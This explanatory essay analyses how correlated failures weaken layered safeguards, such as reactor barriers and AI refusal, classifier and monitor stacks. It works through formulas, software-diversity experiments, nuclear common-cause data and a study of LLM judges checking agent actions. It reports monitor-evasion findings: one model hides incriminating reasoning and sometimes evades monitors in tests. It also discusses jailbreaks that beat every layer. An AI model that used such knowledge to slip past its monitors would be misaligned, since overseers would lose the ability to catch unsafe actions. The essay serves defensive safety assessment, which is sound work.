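# Assessing layered safeguards whose failures are linked, under deep uncertainty

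## What layered safeguards and deep uncertainty are

Layered safeguards are protections placed one behind another, so that a harmful event has to get past all of them to do damage. Nuclear plants, aircraft, hospitals and AI companies depend on them. Each safeguard is a layer, and all the layers that protect one system make up its stack. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to stop. The joint miss rate is the share that every layer fails to stop, and it determines how much harm gets through.

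Engineers can often measure the miss rate of one layer. The joint miss rate is harder to measure because it depends on whether the layers tend to fail on the same occasions. There may be little evidence about this, or none that the people involved can agree on. Decision analysts call this situation deep uncertainty.

### A reactor and a language model

In the most common kind of nuclear reactor, ceramic pellets hold the uranium and most of the radioactive material that forms inside it. Sealed metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel with its pipework contains the tubes and the cooling water, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Radioactive material reaches the outside only if it gets through every barrier. The safeguards also include how the plant is run. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that nuclear safety requires reliable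 normal operation, as well as surveillance and emergency response in case normal operation breaks down. The physical barriers are made of different materials and mostly fail in different ways, but a long loss of cooling strains all of them.

An AI example is GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of safeguards against people who want the model's help with cyberattacks. Suppose a user asks for a program that breaks into a company's servers. The model's training should lead it to refuse. If it complies anyway, classifiers can block the exchange. These are separate programs that label the user's input, the model's answer or the model's internal activity as harmful or harmless. If the classifiers also miss it, OpenAI can still detect the abuse afterwards and act against the people behind it.

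A further set of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions for steps that nobody authorised, and stops them. When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the work continues. That review is a safeguard against a model that strays from its task, but not against a malicious user, who would be the reviewer. The number of layers therefore depends on the threat, and counting the boxes on a diagram can overstate it.

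OpenAI also published a figure for the first layer. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's refusals alone therefore missed 8.5% of requests on that set. OpenAI did not report in that announcement how many of those the classifiers would have caught, which is needed to calculate the joint miss rate.

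### Defence in depth, Swiss cheese and multiplication

Defence in depth is the design principle behind both cases. Engineers assume that no single protection is good enough, so they add others that can keep the system safe after the first has failed. Dung and Mai contrast this with what they call the unitary model of AI safety, the search for one technique dependable enough to ensure safety on its own. They give two reasons for abandoning that search. Preventing catastrophic harm requires more reliability than one technique is likely to reach, and every technique depends on fallible things, such as programmers and hardware. The second reason is also a concern for layered safeguards, because several layers may depend on the same people and devices.

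The best-known picture of this principle is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each layer is a slice of cheese and the holes are the conditions under which that layer fails. An accident normally happens only if the holes line up through all the slices. The picture is useful because it separates how often a layer fails (the total area of the holes) from which cases it fails on (their position). If three slices are each one-tenth holes and the holes are in the same places, a tenth of all straight paths go through. If the holes are placed at random, about a thousandth do. If no spot has a hole in all three slices, none do.

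People who argue for layers usually have in mind a joint miss rate of one in a thousand. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful cases. Of 100,000 harmful requests, the first layer lets through 10,000, the second lets through a tenth of those, or 1,000, and the third lets through 100. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, so three mediocre safeguards together perform as well as one excellent safeguard.

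The second step applies the second layer's 10% miss rate, which is an average over all harmful requests, to the 10,000 requests that got past the first layer. This assumes that those requests are no harder for the second layer to catch than other harmful requests. If that is true, the failures are independent and the miss rates multiply. If the first layer missed them because someone had disguised them unusually well, the second layer will probably miss more than a tenth of them, and the third an even larger share.

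Dung and Mai show how much it matters whether failures are linked, using an example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the probability stays at 0.1, and a single technique with a failure probability of 0.01 would be ten times safer than all ten combined.

### How far AI developers rely on layers

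According to the second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers are adopting defence in depth, which combines safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is organised around defence in depth. Sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, contain models during research. During internal use, alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and the model is closely monitored. Protections against misuse and misalignment follow at release.

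Anthropic offers the same model with two different stacks of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable is open to everyone and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly. The difference between what the public and a vetted expert can do therefore comes entirely from the layers outside the model.

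Three weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had tested the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, without the extra safeguards the company applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Even with a weak first layer, the safeguards as a whole can still be strong if the classifiers catch what the model lets through, but a test of the model alone cannot show whether they do.

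Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to admitting a link between layers. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If that judgement is wrong, the second line of defence is monitoring, sandboxes, code review and classifiers that block actions. The company thinks catastrophic harm is "likely" to be mitigated if it knows of the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is unnoticed and pervasive. So the second line of defence is weaker when the first has failed. Because these ratings are words rather than numbers, nobody can multiply them to get an overall probability.

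### What makes uncertainty deep

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation define deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. The idea developed in work on long-term policy. *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006) discusses problems so complex and contingent that scientists cannot make definitive predictions about them. *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) lists things that planners have good reason to feel less sure of anticipating, including technological, economic and social developments and changes in the system they want to improve.

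The outcome of a roulette spin is uncertain, but not deeply uncertain, because everyone accepts the same model and probabilities. A casino can use those probabilities to plan.

Ordinary statistical error is also a milder problem than deep uncertainty, because more data of the same kind reduce it. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to a filter, and the filter misses 100. The estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 12%. With 100,000 requests of the same kind, the interval would shrink to about 0.2 percentage points either side of the estimate. But the extra data would not resolve whether next month's requests will be of a different kind, or which of two experts is right about the kinds to expect.

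An analyst who is unsure can still express her uncertainty as a probability, and that may be enough for a single decision-maker who trusts her own judgement. But a developer, a regulator and the public may all have to accept the same set of safeguards. If one expert expects three layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases to miss 0.1% together, and another expects them to miss nearly 10%, the average is about 5%, which neither expert believes. The average also obscures the fact that the decision depends on which expert is right. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under such conditions, methods built on prediction can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

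### Why the link between layers is often deeply uncertain

Joint failures are rare when the layers are good, so a test of ordinary size reveals little about how those failures are linked, and it reveals less as the layers improve. If three independent layers each miss 10% of harmful cases, a test with 1,000 such cases produces one joint miss on average, and about 37% of such tests produce none. A tester who finds none still cannot rule out a joint miss rate of 0.3%, three times what independence would give. If each layer's miss rate were 1% instead, the expected number would fall to one joint miss in a million cases.

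Some joint failures leave no record. Anthropic has Claude assess many of its conversations for harm right after it replies, and passes the results on for offline review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that this self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 picks out 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A conversation that both safeguards miss isn't counted, so the 78% measures agreement with the classifier, which may differ from the share of harm that the self-assessment catches. Because the same model writes the reply and assesses it, there is reason to suspect that failures of its self-assessment are linked to failures of its refusals, but these figures don't measure that link.

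Waiting for more data on rare failures is not enough, because the safeguards change while the evidence accumulates. Jailbreak tests show that refusals improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model also became harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors check, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. Because the new model strengthened one layer and weakened another, earlier knowledge of how the two fail together was out of date.

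Even good results become hard to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and its other alignment tests point the same way, but a model whose reasoning reveals less would also draw fewer flags.

Attackers also change, and unlike radioactive material, they do so deliberately. Someone who finds a wording that gets past every layer will use it again and may share it, so a kind of request that was almost unknown last month can make up much of this month's harmful traffic. Defenders update their safeguards in response. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards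 and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Because a miss rate can change by a factor of 270 between two versions, last year's figure is a poor guide to this year's, and the same must be true of any figure for how often layers fail together.

Researchers and developers working on the problem do not claim to have it under control. Dung and Mai say the question of whether different techniques would fail in new circumstances is uncertain "by its very nature". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI adopts safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) as a long-term aim, but concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after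 disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### An example stack and four ways to assess it

A small invented example is enough to compare methods. Three identical layers protect a system. Most harmful cases are ordinary, and each layer misses a share q of them, where q is 10%. The rest, a share h of all harmful cases, are hard for all three layers, perhaps because they use a new disguise, and each layer misses a larger share r of them. Within each group the layers fail independently, so their failures are linked only because a hard case is hard for all three. If h is zero, the stack misses 0.1% of harmful cases, as in the multiplication argument. An analyst who has tested with ordinary cases knows q well but knows next to nothing about r and h, which determine how far the real joint miss rate lies above 0.1%.

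Analysts can judge such a stack with four methods. In one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input, holds the others fixed and records how much the joint miss rate changes. In exploratory scenario analysis, a computer works through many combinations of assumptions, called "futures", and the analyst looks for those in which too much harm gets through. In robust decision making, the analyst looks for the option that does acceptably across many futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends this method for futures that are hard to predict. In an adversarial stress test, people or programs attack the actual stack and change their attack whenever a layer stops it.

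## What correlated failure does to the chance that every layer fails

All four methods need to calculate the joint miss rate from the miss rates of single layers. If failures are independent, the joint rate is the product of the single-layer rates. If failures are linked, calculating the joint rate for two layers takes one more number, describing the link between them. With three or more layers, even knowing that number for every pair does not determine the joint rate.

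### The formula for two layers

Suppose testers send the same harmful cases to two layers and record a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch. The average of a layer's entries is its miss rate, p1 for the first layer and p2 for the second. The product of a case's two entries is 1 only if both layers missed it, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate.

The covariance of two records is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, which here is the joint miss rate minus p1p2. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, phi. A record of 0s and 1s with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so it follows that

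joint miss rate = p1p2 + phi × √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is the result of multiplication, and the second corrects it for linked failures. The formula is exact, not an approximation.

For two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. If phi is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. Of 100,000 harmful requests, the first layer lets through 10,000, and the second lets through 5,500 of those, instead of the 1,000 it would let through if the failures were independent. The second layer still misses 10% of all harmful requests, but 55% of the ones that get past the first layer. The second layer is still worth having, because without it the stack would miss 10%.

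Much weaker links also matter, especially between good layers. With phi at 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% together miss 1.9%, almost twice the 1% expected if they were independent. At the same phi, two layers that each miss 1% together miss about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected if they were independent.

### Limits on the joint miss rate and on phi

The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two layers' miss rates, p1 and p2, because every joint miss is also a miss by the better layer. It cannot fall below zero, or below p1 + p2 − 1 where that is positive. For example, layers that miss 60% and 70% of cases must have a joint miss rate of at least 30%, because their separate miss rates add up to 130%. For two layers that each miss 10% of cases, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so phi can be anywhere from about −0.11 to 1.

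Phi cannot reach 1 if the two layers' miss rates differ, because a correlation of 1 requires them to miss exactly the same cases. Suppose one layer misses 5% of cases and the other 20%. Even at worst, when the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses, the better layer alone catches another 15% of cases. The largest possible phi is √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1))), where p1 is the smaller miss rate and p2 the larger. In this example, it is 0.46.

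For this pair, a phi of 0.46 means that the weaker layer catches nothing the better one misses, even though the value looks moderate. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, therefore reports phi both as a raw value and as a share of its maximum.

### Both layers must face the same inputs

A common way of testing AI safeguards does not measure the phi used in the formula, as Alotaibi and Ahmed explain in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). Testers attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tuned to beat that one, and then compare which harmful requests got through. Suppose a request for help with a bomb gets past a filter in one wording and past a classifier in another. Testers would record that both layers missed the request, even if no single wording gets past both. A phi calculated from such records measures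 whether the safeguards are vulnerable to the same kinds of request, not how often one prompt defeats both.

If one layer rewrites the prompt, the next judges a different text from the one it would have seen on its own, so testers have to run the assembled stack to find its joint miss rate. They also have to measure that rate on the assembled stack when an attacker looks for prompts that every layer misses.

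### Why figures for pairs do not settle the result for three layers

Suppose three layers each miss half of all harmful cases, and a quarter of the cases get past both layers in any pair. Phi is then zero for every pair. If the three layers were fully independent, an eighth of the cases would get past all three. But the same figures also fit two very different stacks. Both stacks in this table face four equally common kinds of case.

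| Kind of case | Layers that miss it in stack A | Layers that miss it in stack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | All three |
| 2 | First and third | First only |
| 3 | Second and third | Second only |
| 4 | None | Third only |

In both stacks, each layer misses two of the four kinds, and any two layers miss one kind in common. No case gets past every layer of stack A, but a quarter of cases get past every layer of stack B.

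The same problem arises with better layers. If three layers each miss 10% of cases and every pair is independent, any two will both miss 1% of cases, but all three together may miss anything from 0% to 1%. An engineer who confirms that every pair is independent and then multiplies the three rates gets 0.1%, and the true figure could be ten times that.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee criticised an earlier model of software failures partly because it worked out larger joint failures from figures for pairs. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could represent failures whose probability changes from one input to the next, and modelled that change directly instead.

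### Shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee worked at NASA's Langley Research Center when engineers hoped to make flight-control software safer through redundancy. Separate teams would each write a version of the same program, and a vote among the versions would determine each output. Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs written by teams working independently do not necessarily fail independently.

They compare the programs to a pair of coins. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another a 0.6 chance. If someone chooses the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. The chance that both do is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, compared with 0.25 if the tosses were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first is a slight sign that the condition favours tails, which makes a tail on the second slightly more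 likely.

With software, the input takes the place of the condition. The difficulty of an input is the share of all the programs that might have been written for the task that would fail on it. Two separately written versions both fail on a given input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

joint failure probability = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

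The variance is zero if all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise. When it is positive, separately written versions will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The excess depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs, so it can occur even when average difficulty is low.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes the same effect in hardware, using a model by R. P. Hughes. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps of the same type, either of which is enough, and each fails 10% of the time. If every situation gives each pump the same 10% chance of failure, both fail 1% of the time. If instead every pump of that type fails in one situation out of ten and none fails in the other nine, both fail 10% of the time, so the second pump adds no protection.

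Predicted reliability can differ greatly from actual reliability even if most inputs cause no trouble. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example in which all possible programs handle the same 99% of demands correctly. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands on average. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of demands, but both actually fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

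Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many extra program versions linked failures could require. In one hypothetical case, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. A designer would need seventeen versions to get the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, but would think five were enough if they assumed that the versions failed independently.

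Programs written by AI systems also have linked failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which such programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected if their failures were independent.

### The example stack in numbers

The example stack introduced earlier is a simple case of shared difficulty, in which harmful cases are either ordinary or hard. Each of its three layers misses 10% of ordinary cases. Suppose that 5% of harmful cases are hard (h = 0.05) and that each layer misses 90% of those (r = 0.9). The table shows 100,000 harmful cases passing through the stack.

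| Stage | Ordinary cases left | Hard cases left | All cases left | Share of arriving cases that the layer missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | |
| After the first layer | 9,500 | 4,500 | 14,000 | 14% |
| After the second layer | 950 | 4,050 | 5,000 | 36% |
| After the third layer | 95 | 3,645 | 3,740 | 75% |

Tested alone on the full mix of cases, each layer misses 14%. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.14³, or 0.27%, but the joint miss rate is 3.7%, almost fourteen times higher. An analyst who had tested the layers only on ordinary cases would expect 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of 37.

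The later layers do badly because the earlier ones remove mostly easy cases. Hard cases make up 5% of the traffic reaching the first layer, 32% at the second and 81% at the third. A fourth identical layer would stop only 12% of the cases that get past the third.

For any two of the layers, Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives a joint miss rate of 5%, which matches the table's figure after the second layer. This is the sum of the average difficulty squared, 0.14² = 1.96%, and the variance in difficulty, h(1 − h)(r − q)² = 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.8² = 3.04%. Phi for each pair is 0.0304 / (0.14 × 0.86), or about 0.25. Even with this correlation, which many people would call weak, the stack lets through fourteen times as much as it would if its layers failed independently.

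The 3.7% figure depends on the assumption that the layers fail independently within each group. Littlewood and his co-authors discuss the same approach for software, where assessors sort the demands on a system into classes and multiply the failure probabilities within each class. Because some demands in a class will usually be harder than others, they treat the result as an upper limit on the reliability anyone should claim. Likewise, if some hard cases are harder than others for all three layers, the true joint miss rate is above 3.7%.

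### Layers that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to versions that come out of the same kind of development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built with different methods. An input can then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the formula becomes

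joint failure probability = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

Giving two layers of the example stack different hard cases shows how much this could help. The first layer misses 90% of one group that makes up 5% of all cases, the second misses 90% of a different 5%, and each misses 10% of everything else. Each layer still misses 14% of all cases, but their joint miss rate is now 1.8%, slightly below the 1.96% that independence would give and far below the 5% for layers with the same hard cases. Almost all of the improvement comes from removing the shared hard cases, and very little comes from the negative correlation.

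Counting on a negative correlation in advance would be risky. Littlewood and colleagues see no current way to justify that assumption for a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data and got one positive result and one negative. The negative result came from a rather contrived case in which researchers had planted errors in programs.

Diversifying the layers can also raise the joint miss rate if the new layer is too inaccurate. Suppose two linked layers each miss 14% of cases, and 5% of cases get past both. If a developer replaces one of them with a completely independent layer that misses half of all cases, the joint miss rate rises to 0.14 × 0.5, or 7%.

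### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe linked failures with a single number, the beta factor. It is the probability that, when one component fails, a common cause has made the others fail as well. For n identical layers with miss rate p, this means that a share β of each layer's misses comes from causes that defeat the whole stack, while the rest occur independently. If miss rates are small, then approximately

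joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

For three layers that each miss 10%, a beta factor of 0.1 gives a joint miss rate of 1.07%, almost eleven times the 0.1% for independent layers. Shared failures contribute 1% and independent failures contribute 0.07%. Adding layers reduces only the independent part, so in this model no number of layers can bring the joint miss rate below 1%.

The formula is convenient, but Littlewood questions whether one constant factor can capture common failures. Anyone who keeps β fixed while components improve assumes that common failures shrink in proportion to other failures. But common failures may be different in kind, and improving individual components may hardly reduce them. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way.

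In the example stack, the pessimistic view is correct. A beta factor (β) of about 0.26 reproduces the stack's joint miss rate of 3.7%. If engineers improve every layer so that it misses only 5% of ordinary cases but still misses 90% of hard ones, each layer's overall miss rate falls from 14% to 9.25%. With β still at 0.26, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 2.4%. The actual rate falls only from 3.74% to 3.66%, because nearly all the cases that get through are hard ones.

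### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang proposes a measure that is easier to picture. It is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each had the average miss rate of the layers in the stack. The average here is the geometric mean g, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The number of "multiplication-equivalent layers" is

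n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For the example stack, this is ln(0.0374) / ln(0.14), or about 1.67. The three layers therefore reduce harm as much as about one and two-thirds independent layers with the same 14% miss rate would.

The number is lowest when all the other layers also miss everything the best layer misses. The joint miss rate then equals the best layer's miss rate, so the minimum is ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g), which is 1 if all layers have the same miss rate. The example stack's 1.67 is therefore about a third of the way from complete overlap, at 1, to independence, at 3.

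If the layers' miss rates differ, the floor is higher. For the pair with miss rates of 5% and 20%, g is 10% and the floor is 1.3. A developer who sees a result of 1.3 might think the weaker layer adds something, when it adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the floor beside every result.

The number of multiplication-equivalent layers does not measure safety. Two independent layers count as two whether each misses 1% of cases or 50%. The number can even fall when a stack improves. When the engineers halve the example stack's miss rate on ordinary cases, the joint miss rate falls slightly, but the number of equivalent layers drops from 1.67 to 1.39. Each layer's own miss rate falls much more, so the joint miss rate is now proportionally further above what multiplication would give.

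It also doesn't show why layers fail together. They may share a defect, or some cases may be hard to judge. Yang tried to separate these explanations by scoring each case's difficulty by how many other layers missed it. The estimated share due to difficulty ranged from about 32% to 62%, depending on which layers supplied the score and whether a referral to a human counted as a miss. The remainder doesn't prove a shared defect, because the score may measure difficulty badly.

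### Shared ignorance about independent layers

An analyst can also underestimate the joint miss rate of layers that are independent. Suppose three independent layers have the same miss rate, and she thinks it equally likely to be 1% or 19%. If it is 1%, the stack misses 0.0001% of cases, and if it is 19%, the stack misses 0.69%. Her expected joint miss rate should be the average of these, 0.34%. If she instead cubes 10%, the miss rate she expects of each layer, she gets 0.1%, less than a third of the correct figure.

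The arithmetic is the same as for Eckhardt and Lee's coins, but the cause is different. Here difficulty is the same for every case and the analyst doesn't know what it is, whereas in the example stack it varies from case to case. So phi, calculated from a record of which layers missed which cases, would be about zero here.

More testing therefore helps here in a way it would not with shared difficulty. If the analyst sends 1,000 cases to any one of these layers, she will see about 10 misses or about 190, and can then safely multiply the layers' miss rates. In the example stack, where the layers share difficulty, she could measure each layer's 14% miss rate perfectly and still know only that the joint miss rate is between 0% and 14%. To narrow that range, she would have to compare the layers' results on the same cases.

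The two stacks also perform differently in use. Out of 100,000 harmful cases, the example stack will let through about 3,740. The stack with the unknown miss rate will let through either almost none or about 690, even though the analyst expects 343 on average.

This matters when a system must meet a fixed requirement. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini distinguish the average failure probability from the chance that one particular system is good enough. Suppose a regulator allows a joint miss rate of up to 0.5%. The analyst's average of 0.34% is within the limit, but there is an even chance that the particular stack she is assessing exceeds it.

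Uncertainty has this effect only if it is shared between the layers. If learning one layer's miss rate would not change the analyst's estimates for the others, the expected joint miss rate is still 0.1%, even if she is just as unsure about each layer. Uncertainty can be shared when developers test all their layers on the same benchmark. If its cases are easier than real attacks, all the estimated miss rates will be too low.

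The 0.34% figure also depends on the analyst giving the two miss rates even odds. If the people who must approve the stack cannot agree on any odds, they are left with two possible joint miss rates that differ by a factor of almost 7,000.

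## How often safeguards have been found to fail together

The formulas for linked failure are useful only with a rough estimate of the link's strength. Researchers have measured that strength for a few kinds of safeguard, starting with computer programs in the 1980s. The results range from no detectable link to a link strong enough to remove most of the benefit of a second layer.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

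*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

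Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But on some cases eight programs failed at once. If programs this reliable had failed independently, the chance of even one such case in a million tests would have been less than one in a billion. Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level", as quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog.

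The students could make the same mistakes without copying from each other. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

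The experiment covered only one problem, and the programmers were students. It also used a strict standard, counting a program as having failed a case if any of 241 results was wrong, although only the launch decision was a real output. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment shows that programs developed separately do not necessarily fail independently, but it doesn't give engineers a correlation they could apply to other software.

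Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when failure rates must be as low as life-critical software requires. They also argue that subjective arguments are too weak to take the place of an experiment.

Interest in N-version programming has returned because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. But the versions still do not fail independently. In the test of coding agents described earlier, programs failed together nearly four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

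### Common-cause failures in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers estimate linked failure from operating records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of common-cause failures at American plants. Following written NRC guidance, staff search the plants' equipment failure reports, decide which events count as common-cause failures and enter them by type. According to the NRC's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, the 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data to reflect the industry's current performance.

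The NRC estimates linked failures separately for different kinds of equipment, so a nuclear plant has no single beta factor. It publishes the estimates as alpha factors and as "multiple Greek letter" parameters, both of which give more detail than one beta factor. An alpha factor is the share of failure events that involve a given number of components. The multiple Greek letter parameters start with beta and add letters for failures that spread to a third or fourth component.

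Suppose the records for pairs of pumps contain 100 failure events, 95 of which disabled one pump and 5 of which disabled both. The alpha factor for double failures is the share of events that disabled both pumps, or 5%. The beta factor is the share of individual pump failures that happened in those double events. The 100 events include 105 pump failures, 10 of them in double events, so beta is 10/105, or about 9.5%. Mistaking one for the other would misstate the link by a factor of almost two.

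The estimate also depends on which plants it includes. NRC's *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update, Revision 1* corrected a selection rule that had included plants with only one turbine-driven pump in their auxiliary feedwater system. Such a plant can add single failures but cannot add joint ones, so including it makes the link look weaker than it is.

A similar database would be hard to build for AI safeguards, because developers replace each safeguard before many years of records on it can accumulate.

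### One rule layer and four AI judges

AI researchers can still use Knight and Leveson's method of giving several layers the same cases and counting the joint failures. Yang did this with safeguards for AI agents. An agent with access to software tools can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so developers often have each proposed action checked before it runs.

Yang collected verdicts from five safeguard layers on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which were harmful enough that a safeguard should block them. One layer was a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were language models that read and judged each action: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

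Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If they had failed independently, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. Haiku missed 29 of the 59 actions that Opus missed, and Sonnet was even less help, missing 49 of them.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of harmful actions on its own. Only 1.3%, or 7 actions, got past both the rule layer and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed about 12% of the actions that got past Opus, so those actions were no harder for the rules to catch than harmful actions in general.

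The other pairs followed the same pattern. Under Yang's stricter scoring method, phi ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 for the six pairs of judges and from −0.03 to 0.05 for the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge. Any two judges amounted to between 1.2 and 1.4 multiplication-equivalent layers, and all four judges together to only 1.65. The rule layer and one judge amounted to between 1.9 and 2.1.

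The judges are more strongly linked than the layers of the example stack, where phi is 0.25. But even these measurements do not settle the values of q, r and h for a stack of judges. Two very different sets of values reproduce the results for Haiku and Opus:

| | Few, very hard cases | More, moderately hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are hard (h) | 6% | 15% |
| Miss rate on hard cases (r) | 91% | 58.5% |
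| Miss rate on ordinary cases (q) | 5.4% | 2% |
| Each judge's overall miss rate | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate of two judges | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Joint miss rate after adding a third such judge | 4.5% | 3.0% |

An analyst could know everything about the pair and still not know whether a third judge of the same kind was worth paying for. The third judge would stop about one in seven of the cases that get past the pair in the left-hand column, and more than two in five in the right-hand column.

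### Why Yang did not claim independence

The rule layer and the judges could still be linked even though no link was found, because seven joint misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate of the rule layer and Opus runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be almost twice what we would expect if the two failed independently.

Yang used an odds ratio to try to show that any link was small. The ratio is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules caught. If the judge and the rules fail independently, the ratio is 1. Before collecting the final Claude verdicts, Yang decided to count any link as small if the whole 90% interval for the ratio lay between 0.5 and 2.

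None of the four pairs passed. Three had so few joint misses that the interval would have been too wide even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth pair, the rule layer and Sonnet, had enough data, but its interval ran from 0.36 to 1.35, so the two may fail together less often than independent layers would.

Yang tried a looser test, which only required phi to be below 0.3, and checked it by running the judge pairs through it. All four pairs with the rule layer passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, a clearly linked pair with an odds ratio of 8.5, so Yang rejected the test.

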